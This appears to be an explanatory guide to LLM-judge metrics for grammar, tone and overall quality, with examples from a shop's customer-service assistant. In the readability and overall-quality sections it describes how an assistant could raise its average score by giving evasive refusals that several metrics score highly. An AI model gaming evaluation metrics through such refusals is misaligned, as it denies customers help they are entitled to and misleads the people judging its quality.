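| | Microsoft fluency | Bedrock readability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3, competent (0.50) | 4, excellent (1.00) |
| Ornate | 5, exceptional (1.00) | 2, fair (0.50) |

A company that averaged the two rubrics' scores into a single "writing quality" score would give both sentences 0.75. Both rubrics penalise disjointed text and require varied sentences at the top level, but they conflict over vocabulary and complexity, which are the main ways competent replies differ. Users complain about unclear answers, so the readability rubric is probably closer to what the shop's customers want.

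Readability scores can rise while customers get less help. AWS instructs the judge to grade readability regardless of what the answer says, and adds that a purely evasive response "most likely has excellent readability". That is reasonable for a measure of reading ease, but an assistant that started answering every difficult question with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" could improve its average score.

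### The ceiling problem

Competent writers score close to the maximum on any strict grammar scale. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the human ratings in SummEval and found that the experts' median fluency rating was 5 out of 5 for 86% of the 1,600 summaries, even though the systems that wrote them predate today's assistants. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026), native speakers rated text by three recent models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the models received only a topic, their Indonesian averaged between 4.76 and 4.99 out of 5, depending on text length.

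Grammar scores that hardly vary cannot predict much about customer satisfaction. Suppose that 90% of a shop's replies to customers score 5 for grammar and 10% score 4, and that 20% of replies leave the customer dissatisfied. Even if every reply that scored 4 left the customer dissatisfied, half of the dissatisfied customers would have received a reply that scored 5.

Statisticians call the general effect range restriction. If a score correlates with satisfaction at *r* in a varied sample, the correlation to expect in a narrower sample is

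r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where *u* is the standard deviation of the scores in the narrow sample divided by their standard deviation in the varied one. The formula assumes that satisfaction rises with the score in a straight line and with equal scatter throughout.

Suppose that grammar scores across a mixture of good and broken English have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with satisfaction, a generous assumption. The shop's scores are 90% fives and 10% fours, which gives a standard deviation of 0.3, so *u* is 0.3. The expected correlation is then 0.18 / 0.82, or about 0.22, and grammar would account for about 5% of the variation in satisfaction, down from 36%. The correlation falls because the shop's scores vary less. The judge is just as accurate, and customers would still dislike broken English if they received it.

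Range restriction may also affect agreement between people. Two native speakers rated each of Sinanta's texts. The rank correlation between their ratings was 0.77 in Acehnese, a language of Indonesia in which the models often wrote badly, but only 0.24 in Indonesian, where nearly everything scored close to 5. Javanese fits this pattern less well, because the correlation was only 0.33 even though average ratings were around 4. Different people also rated each language, which may explain some of the variation.

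Microsoft's rubric separates flawless replies more finely, because a plain one gets only a 3 and higher scores depend on vocabulary and sentence structure. If customers prefer plain replies, higher fluency scores could go with lower satisfaction.

### Detecting errors

Current models are good at finding ordinary grammar mistakes but poor at finding subtle ones. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested whether 53 models could tell if single sentences in 30 languages contained a grammar or spelling problem. Professional linguists wrote the sentences, half with errors, and kept only those that at least two of five test models misjudged. In one published example, a Finnish sentence about going to Thailand, the country's name has the wrong case ending.

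Burkert and colleagues scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for chance. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.36, and the median model scored −0.02. GPT-4o, for which Microsoft tuned its fluency prompt, had one of the lowest scores, but it was also one of the five models the linguists had tried to fool. Asking a model to reason first usually raised its score, but Grok 4.20's fell from 0.20 to nearly zero.

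Models that had been near chance on the difficult sentences scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on sentences that the linguists had not selected for difficulty. GPT-5.5, for example, went from 0.18 to 0.90. A company can therefore expect a strong judge to notice "I like play soccer", but not necessarily a mistake that many native speakers make. On the difficult sentences, the models also missed errors more often than they raised false alarms, by about 1.2 to 1.

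Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. A judge that detects 95% of faulty sentences and passes 95% of correct ones has a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.90 on a test with equal numbers of each. If only 1% of an assistant's sentences contain an error, the same judge will flag about 59 sentences in every 1,000, and only 9 or 10 of those will be faulty. Its coefficient on that assistant's sentences would be about 0.38.

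### Grading fluency

To match a human rater's grammar grade, a model judge must find the errors and agree with the rater on how many errors each level allows. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using 258 essays by school-age learners of English. Two trained raters had graded each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, including grammar, and the judges received the same descriptions of the levels as the raters.

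For grammar, the two human raters gave the same grade 50.4% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the human grade on 19.0% of essays, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 3.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna on 1.6%. On average, the models graded between one and two levels below the human grade, but rounding up the raters' averages accounted for about a quarter of a level of that gap. Luna gave 192 of the 258 essays the lowest grade, which the raters used only once in 516 grammar ratings.

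Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters had learned in training to compare each essay with those of other learners. The judges had only the written levels and a note that 5 meant "native-like facility", so they may have used native speakers as the standard. Rao and Callison-Burch could not test this directly, but they tried raising all the judges' grades by one level. The three judges then matched the human grades 47–60% of the time across the six traits, while the raters matched each other 51% of the time. Much of the disagreement was therefore about where the levels lie. Perplexity's Decider, a model built to choose among fixed answers, reached 51% with no adjustment, so the disagreement was not inevitable.

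Haldar's team found similar harshness in two open-weight judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. Their prompt used SummEval's original definition of fluency. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would have matched the experts' median rating 86% of the time. Gemma 3 matched it 13% of the time, and Qwen 3.5 matched it 25% of the time. The summaries were entirely in lower case, and the rubric mentions capitalization, which may explain some of the low scores. The judges were somewhat better at ordering the summaries, with rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30.

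Haldar and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the experts' ratings from the judges' internal activations, the numbers a model computes before it writes its grade. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On summaries not used in training, the judges' own grades had an alpha of −0.42 for Gemma 3 and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5, while the classifiers reached 0.56 and 0.60. Classifiers that used only the probabilities the judges assigned to the five grades reached 0.38 and 0.39. Much of the failure therefore came from converting an assessment into the right grade, and a company with enough human ratings could correct part of it.

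A judge can grade learners' essays harshly yet miss errors in *M-GATE* because the essays contain many obvious mistakes, while each *M-GATE* sentence contains at most one subtle mistake.

### Languages other than English

Judges are less dependable in languages with little training data, but not consistently so. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares judge models with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for the overall correctness of the Bashkir, the last too weak to distinguish from chance. The judges' average scores for the tested models also covered a narrower range, from 1.89 to 2.89, compared with 1.16 to 3.82 for native speakers. On language correctness, the judges ranked a version of GPT-2,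 an architecture from 2019, above the much newer YandexGPT-5-Lite, while native speakers ranked it below.

*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which covers ten African languages, reports instead that GPT-5.2 scored 100 samples lower than native speakers did on linguistic accuracy, but came closer to their scores on coherence and naturalness. These comparisons use average scores, and a judge can match people's average while ranking individual answers differently. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a comparison in which a model judge and lawyers rated summaries of legal rulings. Their scores correlated at 0.27 to 0.30 on verifiable details such as the articles of law, but at only 0.07 on clarity and coherence.

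### When a grammar metric is still useful

A grammar or fluency metric is most useful where the writing is still uneven. In Acehnese, the models in Sinanta's study averaged only 2.6 to 3.1 out of 5 when given just a topic, so fluency scores had plenty of room to vary. In Minangkabau, another Indonesian language, scores for five-word sentences rose from 3.50 to 4.32 when the prompt included example sentences and words from a dictionary. Native speakers gave these ratings, and a company that wanted to replace them with a judge model would first have to check the model in the language being graded. Microsoft's fluency metric would not work for either language because it supports only English.

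Model-graded grammar and fluency metrics are also useful for evaluating small models. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026) describes compact Romanian models trained from scratch on synthetic stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores the models' text for fluency and coherence from 0 to 100 and lists each grammatical error with a correction. The project also runs LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, and uses Gemini's scores only to compare its own models with one another.

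A company whose assistant already writes excellent English can still use a grammar metric as a regression check, to test whether an update has broken something that used to work. For example, when Sinanta and colleagues added examples and dictionary words to their prompts, the fluency of Vietnamese paragraphs fell from 4.72 to 3.54, although the same change had helped in Minangkabau.

The false alarms that make individual flags unreliable matter less for this purpose. With the detector described above, a rise in the true error rate from 1% to 10% of sentences would raise the share of flagged sentences from about 6% to 14%, which is easy to see in a sample of a few thousand sentences. A list of errors works better here than a fluency grade because staff can check each error, and a plain, correct reply counts as having no errors instead of scoring 3 out of 5.

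## Tone metrics

A grammatically perfect reply can still sound cold, which Microsoft's training page *Custom prompt-based evaluators* gives as a reason for companies to write their own metrics for qualities such as friendliness. Amazon's built-in tone metric scores professionalism instead, and a change that raises a reply's score for one of these qualities can lower its score for the other.

### Professional or friendly

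Bedrock's metric is "professional style and tone". Microsoft has no equivalent among the metrics described so far, but its *Custom evaluators* gives an example friendliness rubric for customers to adapt. Both the Bedrock metric and the friendliness rubric have five levels.

| Level | Bedrock: professional style and tone | Microsoft: friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0: almost nothing is professional | 1: unfriendly or hostile |
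| Second | 1: some elements fit a professional setting, most do not | 2: mostly unfriendly |
| Middle | 2: a roughly even mix | 3: neutral |
| Fourth | 3: almost all of it fits | 4: mostly friendly |
| Highest | 4: all of it fits, with nothing to change | 5: very friendly |

AWS never defines "professional", which would mean different things to a law firm and a skateboard shop, leaving the interpretation to the judge model. The prompt includes the customer's question, but none of the five levels refers to it, so the same standard applies to replies to a bereaved customer and a curious one. Only AWS's helpfulness prompt mentions whether the tone suits the reader, as one of twelve factors. The levels also mostly measure how much of the reply is professional. A long, polite reply with one insulting sentence could still be rated "almost entirely" professional, which scores 3 out of 4.

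Microsoft defines friendliness as warmth and approachability, and its judge model is given only the reply. Microsoft's example sets the pass threshold at 3, so a neutral reply passes. The two sample replies are an apology for a faulty watch, with an offer to replace it, and "I will not apologize for my behavior!" Almost any judge model could tell these apart, so they don't test the rubric.

Suppose the shop's parcel misses Friday, and the customer writes that she is upset because her daughter had nothing to open on her birthday. The assistant could send either of these:

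- **Formal:** "We apologise for the delay to your order. We have dispatched a replacement, which will arrive on Saturday before noon."
- **Warm:** "Oh no, I'm so sorry! What a rotten thing to happen on her birthday. I've popped another one in the post and it'll be with you by Saturday lunchtime!"

Scored by hand against the rubrics, the formal reply gets the full 4 for professionalism but a neutral 3 for friendliness. The warm reply gets 5 for friendliness and perhaps 2 for professionalism, because it uses "Oh no", "rotten" and "popped". The two metrics rank the replies in opposite orders, although both contain the same apology and delivery time.

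Neither ranking shows which reply this customer would prefer. She might find the warm one comforting, but if she had already written three times, she might find its cheerfulness insulting and want only the delivery time. The right tone depends on what has happened to her, which neither rubric includes.

### Two kinds of disagreement

People can disagree about whether a reply is warm or about whether the situation calls for warmth. To separate these kinds of disagreement, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, showed seven people 21 pairs of replies on which judge models had disagreed. They asked which reply had more of a particular quality, such as clarity or detail, and then which was better overall. Any two people agreed 92.8% of the time about the individual qualities, but only 57.6% of the time about the better reply. The pairs were few and hand-picked, and agreement about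 the better reply would probably be higher on ordinary replies.

Judge models showed the same pattern on a much larger collection. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the individual qualities but differed in how much weight they gave each one. For example, the choices of Google's Gemma 3 27B depended more on empathy than on correctness. Even when a judge correctly identifies the warmer reply, a company can therefore be wrong to treat that reply as the better one.

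Tone scores can also reflect cultural bias. Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, compared how Japanese raters and six judge models scored emails by native and non-native writers. The raters scored the non-native emails lower on fluency, status and solidarity, the most social of the three dimensions. All six models showed the same bias but understated the gap in solidarity. The models also distinguished between learners with different first languages, which the raters did not. Matching the raters more closely would not clearly have been an improvement, since the models would have copied more of their prejudice.

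### When a judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other

In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) had language models play customers with ten different personalities who were looking for hotels and restaurants. Another model acted as the booking assistant, sometimes adapting its manner to the customer. Two judge models, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, then compared pairs of conversations to predict which assistant the customer would find more satisfying.

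To check the judges, the researchers gave 175 of the pairs to human raters, two per pair. The raters considered tone, helpfulness, responsiveness, clarity and fit with the customer's way of communicating, but not whether the booking succeeded. They could also answer "About the same". The figures in brackets are kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

| | Judge and human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
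| All ratings | 59.0% (0.337) | 47.4% (0.189) |
| Without ties | 76.3% (0.525) | 65.1% (0.304) |

Some of the judges' advantage comes from rarely calling ties. Gemma 4 called a tie for 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini for 7.4%, while people did so in 22% of ratings. Two people who each call that many ties, often on different pairs, will frequently disagree for that reason alone. A judge that never calls a tie disagrees for that reason only in the 22% of ratings where the person calls one. If such a judge matched people's clear choices 65.1% of the time, as often as people matched each other, its overall agreement with people would be about 51% (0.78 × 65.1%), compared with 47.4% between people. By this rough estimate, ties account for 3 or 4 points of the 12-point gap between the judges and the humans.

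A company using model judges to compare two tones would get a winner for nearly every pair, including many where people notice no difference.

The rest of the advantage is less remarkable than it sounds, because a rater's score reflects partly what most people would think and partly that rater's own taste, mood or misreading. Both raters' quirks lower their agreement with each other, while a judge that tracked only the common opinion would add none. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.25, a judge that always gave the average score of a very large group would correlate with each rater at √0.25, or 0.5. A judge can therefore exceed the agreement between individual raters, although *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls human agreement "the practical ceiling" for a judge on subjective rubrics.

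The way researchers combine human ratings can also make a model judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined ratings of how well programmers' notes explained their changes to code. On the notes that raters disputed, GPT-4's agreement with the raters' median score was 0.63, against 0.40 among the raters. But a median is steadier than any one person's score. When the paper also compared each rater with the median of the others, human agreement rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their judges with individual raters.

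Their result is good evidence that judges can predict which assistant an outsider will think the customer preferred. But the customers were simulated, so nobody could check whether the outsiders were right. A real customer's reaction may depend on the personal taste that a consensus opinion leaves out.

### Some traits are easier to judge than others

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared model and human ratings of five traits that affect how an assistant comes across. The 25 models each answered 20 prompts several times. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the answers, but none rated answers from its own developer's models. In addition, 151 people rated 300 of the answers.

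On single answers, the correlation between the judges' and the human raters' average ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. For single answers, the table shows the intraclass correlation, a related measure. For each model's average rating, it shows ordinary correlations. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement.

| Trait | What a high rating means | Among people, single answers | Judges and people, single answers | Judges and people, model averages |
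|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | cautious, quick to refuse | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | original, confident, opinionated | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | stays in scope, withholds judgment | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Disagreement among people limits how closely any judge can match their ratings, but it doesn't fully explain why the judges did worse on deference than on guardedness. If people's average ratings have a reliability of 0.43, even a perfect judge should correlate with them at only about √0.43, or 0.66. The judges' correlation of 0.60 for guardedness is close to that limit. For deference, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.45, far above the 0.14 they reached. The judges also agreed less with each other about deference,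 with an average correlation between pairs of 0.32, compared with 0.83 for guardedness.

A refusal or a warning is visible in the text, but whether a reply defers too much depends on what people expect of an assistant, as does much of what a company might call good tone. Model judges and people seem to have used different standards even for verbosity. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with only 0.44 for people's ratings.

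The model averages agree better because individual errors partly cancel out, as they do with repeated grading. Contreras chose the 300 answers to cover the full range of judge scores. A shop's own answers would probably span a narrower range, which would lower its single-answer figures.

### Empathy: experts, lay raters and recipients

The most detailed evidence on warmth comes from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025). Three communication experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and three language models answered the same questions about 21 aspects of empathy in 200 text conversations where one person described a problem and another offered support. The main analysis used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

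The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences between scores more than small ones. Across the 21 aspects, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and the judge model, but only 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. (The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 0.20, but the results for the individual aspects support 0.33.) The crowdworkers also gave higher ratings than the experts, on average, on 18 of the 21 aspects. A company that replaced untrained raters with a good judge model would probably get closer to expert opinion.

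The judge's weakest result was on whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions, which matters a great deal to an upset customer. Its agreement with the experts was 0.17, while pairs of experts agreed at 0.35 to 0.51. People without training struggled with this too. One supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as something everyone has. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed with the experts, and the others took the remark as validation, encouragement to say more or a sign of understanding.

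For one group of conversations, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On the six aspects they could compare, these recipients' ratings had a median agreement of 0.33 with the crowdworkers' ratings, but only 0.11 with the experts'. The judge matched the experts well, but the experts' ratings were a poor guide to how recipients said they felt. The researchers caution that recipients and crowdworkers may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings look alike without any shared view of empathy. They do not report how well the judge matched the recipients. Still, the comparison is a warning that better-trained raters can agree less with users than crowdworkers do.

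Judges agree more on rankings than on scores for empathy, as they do for other qualities. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, a 2025 benchmark of replies to people seeking mental-health support, measured the reliability of empathy and helpfulness scores. Reliability was 0.73 to 0.91 when only the ordering of the models mattered and 0.29 to 0.74 when the scores had to match.

### Writing a better tone metric

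The simplest improvement is to replace "professional" with a description of what the product's replies should do. The shop could require a reply to a complaint to name the customer's problem, avoid blaming her, give the next step and leave out jokes. The judge would need to see her message as well as the reply.

Kumar's results support this kind of specificity. Within one set of questions, experts agreed at 0.69 on whether a supporter had encouraged the other person to say more, but at 0.43 on whether the supporter had shown understanding. The judge's agreement with the experts on the same two questions was 0.86 and 0.59. A supporter's question is easier to recognise in a transcript than understanding is. However, the two criteria measure different things, so the comparison does not show that rewriting a vague criterion would raise agreement by the same amount. A checklist may also make the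 score more reliable by leaving out the part of tone that customers care about.

Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators* describes a tool for writing such criteria and recommends it for uses including customer support tone. A company using the tool gives each criterion a weight, and the judge scores it from 1 to 5. In Microsoft's example, a restaurant booking assistant, tone and clarity share one criterion with a weight of 2 out of 31. The sample booking scores 0.94 overall. If the score for clarity and tone alone fell from 5 to 1, the total would still be 0.89, far above the default pass threshold of 0.5. A company that cares about tone should therefore report it separately or set a minimum for it. Microsoft advises users to compare the scores with their own judgement on a small sample first, which tests whether the judge agrees with the company's staff but not whether it agrees with customers.

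Another remedy is to show the judge rated examples, ideally at each level of the scale. The shop could include the two birthday replies with the scores it wants them to get, which would show whether "popped" counts against a reply. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gives its judge examples with each person's rating and reasons instead of one agreed score, so the examples also show where people disagreed. Examples don't guarantee agreement, though, since Contreras's judges received four and still reached only 0.14 on deference.

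Neither remedy helps when customers want different things. For that, a company could let the judge describe the replies and learn from people's choices how much each quality should count. Cao's team tested this with 87 qualities, using the formula

probability of preferring reply A = σ(*b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₈₇*d*₈₇)

Each *d* records which reply has more of one quality, each *w* is the weight of that quality, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each of 17 datasets. Average agreement with the datasets' preferred answers rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Naming the six most important qualities in a rubric worked less well than fitting weights for the same six on three of four models, and about equally well on the fourth. The preferred answers came from people, AI models or benchmark rules, depending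 on the dataset, so the results show that a judge can adapt to a group's standard, but they don't show that it can adapt to one customer's taste.

Adapting a rubric to each user's personality is riskier. In the booking study, some assistants received a description of the customer's personality. When the description was "disagreeable", two of the three models tended to answer hostility with hostility. The judges' average score for adaptation to these customers rose from 1.29 to 3.17 out of 5. Yet when the same judges chose the more satisfying conversation, they preferred the assistant without the description 68% of the time. Assistants that only had to respond to cues in the conversation did better. With disagreeable customers, the judges preferred them to the unadapted version by 55% to 44%. Both kinds of adaptation slightly lowered the judges' ratings of truthfulness across all customers.

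## Overall quality metrics

Overall quality metrics measure things that grammar and tone metrics don't, such as whether an answer is right, complete and useful. Among Bedrock's built-in metrics, helpfulness comes closest to measuring what the user thought of the answer, but the judge model estimates this from the question and answer alone.

### Bedrock's helpfulness prompt

AWS describes helpfulness as "eager and thoughtful cooperation" and counts an answer as helpful when it meets the explicit and implicit expectations in the request. The judge checks the answer against twelve factors, ignoring any that don't apply. The more factors the answer satisfies, the more helpful it is. The judge then chooses one of seven labels, from "not helpful at all" (0) to "above and beyond" (6).

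About eight of the factors apply to the shop's delivery reply. It meets five of them, as it is coherent, concise and free of clutter, and its style and wording suit a customer. It fails two, because it doesn't solve her problem and isn't specific enough, leaving out whether the parcel will arrive before Friday. Whether it anticipates her needs is debatable, since the tracking page might show a date.

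AWS asks for a holistic rating, so a judge can give more weight to solving the problem than to the other factors. But the prompt gives no weights and doesn't define the seven labels, so one careful judge could call the reply "somewhat helpful" (0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1) and another "somewhat unhelpful" (0.33). None of the factors directly covers whether the answer is true.

The top label might also reward an assistant for adding unrequested tips, even though two of the factors favour brevity. "Yes, it will arrive on Thursday" may be all the customer wants, but few judges would say that it goes above and beyond. If they call it "very helpful", it scores 0.83.

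A judge can infer some implicit expectations. The words "before Friday" suggest a deadline, so a good judge should treat a range of days as an insufficient answer. The judge cannot detect that the parcel is a birthday present or that the tracking page was blank. At best, it estimates what a typical customer would expect, which may work reasonably well for averages but less well for individual replies. If the assistant and the judge are similar models, they may misread a question in the same way, and the judge will then approve an answer to a question the customer didn't ask.

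### Completeness, correctness and evasive replies

Bedrock's completeness metric has two versions. In the version that uses a reference answer from the shop, the judge checks whether the reply leaves out important information that the reference contains. This could work well for questions about the returns policy, but the right answer to the delivery question depends on the customer's order, so someone would have to write a new reference each time.

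When there is no reference answer, the judge rates how much of the "main intent or core request" the reply addresses. AWS tells it not to penalise related extra information or reasonable assumptions, and to consider the overall context and intent if a reply is relevant but indirect. A judge could therefore rate the delivery reply "generally yes" for completeness (0.75) but only "slightly" relevant (0.25), because the relevance rubric gives lower scores to indirect answers. Adding related information can raise the completeness score but should never lower it, so this metric favours longer replies even if the judge itself has no bias towards length.

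The correctness prompt for cases without a reference appears to contain a drafting error. Its instructions describe a reference response that a correct answer must match in meaning, but the template supplies only the question and the reply. The judge will probably rely on its training data instead. That may be good enough for well-known facts, but it leaves the judge with nothing to check the shop's delivery times against. If the judge and the assistant share an error, the metric would count the wrong reply as correct.

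In the version with a reference, AWS tells the judge to accept an answer that matches the reference even if the answer "is not truthful". If the reference is outdated, outdated answers that match it would therefore score well.

The instruction-following metric checks only whether a reply obeys the explicit instructions in the question. AWS tells the judge to answer "Yes" if the reply is purely evasive. If a customer asks for a date in one sentence, a two-sentence reply with the correct date scores 0, while "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" scores 1.

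Evasive replies do well on several other metrics too. The scores below come from applying AWS's rubrics by hand to that refusal.

| Metric | Score, 0 to 1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.00 | the prompt counts evasion as "Yes" |
| Faithfulness | 1.00 | the prompt counts evasion as faithful by default |
| Logical coherence | 1.00 | a reply without an argument automatically gets "Yes" |
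| Readability | 1.00 | the prompt expects evasive replies to be easy to read |
| Professional style and tone | 1.00 | the refusal is polite |
| Relevance | 0.00 | no part of it addresses the question |
| Completeness | 0.00 | it ignores the main request |
| Helpfulness | 0.00 | it gives the customer nothing |

Averaging all eight scores would give the refusal 0.63. Each rule has a rationale, since a refusal can't contradict its source or contain a faulty argument. The problem is treating the average as a measure of quality. Someone who checked Bedrock's separate refusal metric would catch this reply.

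### Rubrics written for each question

A fixed rubric has to be vague enough to suit every question. Google Cloud offers an alternative called adaptive rubrics. A model first reads the user's question and writes a list of pass-or-fail criteria for a good answer. A judge checks the answer against each criterion and gives its reasons. The score is the share of criteria that the answer passes.

In Google's example, a user asks for an optimistic four-sentence summary of an article about renewable energy. The service generates three criteria: the answer must summarise the article, contain exactly four sentences and stay optimistic. The sample answer fails the last because it ends with the challenges facing the electricity grid, so it scores 66.7%.

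For the delivery question, the service might require the reply to state whether the order will arrive before Friday, explain how to track it and be polite. The shop's reply would fail the first criterion and pass the other two. This rubric has better content validity because it includes answering the customer's question. But its criteria still come only from her message, so they can't include the blank tracking page.

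The score is hard to interpret because it depends on how many criteria the model writes. Failing one criterion out of three gives 67%, but failing the same criterion out of ten gives 90%, so adding seven easy criteria raises the score of the same reply. Politeness also counts as much as answering the question. The service could write a different list of criteria each time, so customers comparing two assistants need to save the list and reuse it, which Google lets them do.

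Google's general quality metric works this way, and Google Cloud's *Define your evaluation metrics* recommends it as the default. Each evaluation takes six calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, according to Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics*. Google's documentation explains the method but doesn't compare its scores with those from a fixed rubric.

Other studies show that judges can apply criteria written for particular questions fairly well. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) has 2,593 such criteria for long research reports. It measures agreement between judges and people with macro F1, which is 1 for perfect agreement and gives each possible verdict equal weight. Three judges scored 0.72 to 0.76 when the verdict was pass or fail, at least 12 points below the best agreement between people. They scored 0.53 to 0.57 when partial success was a third option. In *Step-wise Rubric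 Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small open-weight judge agreed with two of the paper's authors on 89.3% of 664 pass-or-fail items, a Cohen's kappa of 0.76.

Model judges agree with people more often when a criterion is objective. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) had people and three judge models compare research plans. The models matched the majority of people 78–84% of the time on whether a plan addressed the requirements, but only 50–66% of the time on whether it was clear how to carry out the plan. So replacing "be helpful" with "give a delivery date" should make grading easier, but replacing it with "be reassuring" may not.

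The direction of the errors also varies. The judges in the research-plan study were stricter than people about whether a plan met a criterion. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found Claude Haiku 4.5 too lenient. Zhu constructed short science answers, each with a ten-item checklist, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. The judge accepted 10.4% of the missing items but rejected 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting a few bad criteria could remove many of the mistakes.

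None of this shows that an adaptive rubric would beat a fixed one on the same answers, and research on adding detail to fixed rubrics gives reason for caution. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges' scores with human ratings from eight datasets. GPT-4 Turbo's average correlation with people was 0.414 when the prompt asked only about quality, 0.468 when it named the criterion and 0.469 when it also defined the criterion and every score. The definitions added almost nothing, perhaps because the judge could already apply terms like "coherence" without them. They helped more on a set of stories with less familiar criteria, raising the average across judges from 0.273 to 0.340. These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may follow definitions more closely. Still, the results suggest that adaptive rubrics will help most when they include something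 the judge wouldn't otherwise check.

More precise rubric wording can also raise agreement between judges without raising their agreement with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found this after rewriting unclear parts of existing rubrics without using any human ratings. The paper also notes that *ResearchRubrics* found worse results when a language model expanded the criteria, which is a warning for any service that has a model write all its criteria.

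### The halo effect

A shop that reports separate scores for correctness, completeness and style presumably wants to know which one needs work, which is possible only if the scores can vary independently. The halo effect, which made people's ratings of the film conversations rise and fall together, makes them less independent. Psychologists have documented it in human ratings since 1920, and Rao and Callison-Burch had their language-model judges grade one criterion at a time partly to avoid it.

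*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same problem in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. Four judge models compared each answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Although the instructions told the judges not to mix the criteria, the rank correlations between most pairs were above 0.93.

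The researchers also tested whether the overall verdict followed from the five scores by fitting a formula that predicted the verdict from them, allowing for curves and interactions. The formula left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without written reasoning. In that last case, a company could explain little about DeepSeek's verdicts by citing its scores for the criteria.

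Both results may have causes other than the judges' failings. The models compared ranged from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and the better ones were probably better at nearly everything. The rubric also linked correctness and conciseness by including the same note for both, that short answers typically score higher. In the two settings where the formula failed to explain 87–90% of the variation in DeepSeek's verdicts, the researchers could not extract a usable score from 13–17% of its judgments and recorded them as "no preference". All four judges are also old models by now.

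Newer LLM judges may show no more halo effect than people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had judges up to Claude Opus 4.6 grade student essays on several traits. He measured halo as the correlation that remained between a rater's trait scores after accounting for the essay's quality and the rater's strictness. On one set of essays, the judges' median was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters. On another, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison in the same study, which used different essays for judges and people, found more halo in the judges, and Sunkavalli considers the question open.

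### Averaging criteria that move together

Overlapping criteria add little to an average. Suppose *k* criteria all vary by the same amount and each pair has a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of their average, as a share of the variance of one criterion, is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / *k*

If five criteria have equal variance and are uncorrelated, the variance of their average is 0.20 times that of a single criterion, because their ups and downs mostly cancel out. If they correlate with each other at 0.93, the ratio is 0.944. The average then correlates with each criterion at √0.944, or 0.97, so it is nearly the same measurement as any one of them. The five criteria then contain about as much information as 1.06 independent ones.

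The five criteria barely differ, so averaging them adds little. If each had a correlation of 0.40 with user satisfaction, their average would reach only 0.41, compared with 0.60 if the criteria correlated with one another at 0.3. Learning the weights from user feedback would probably not help much either.

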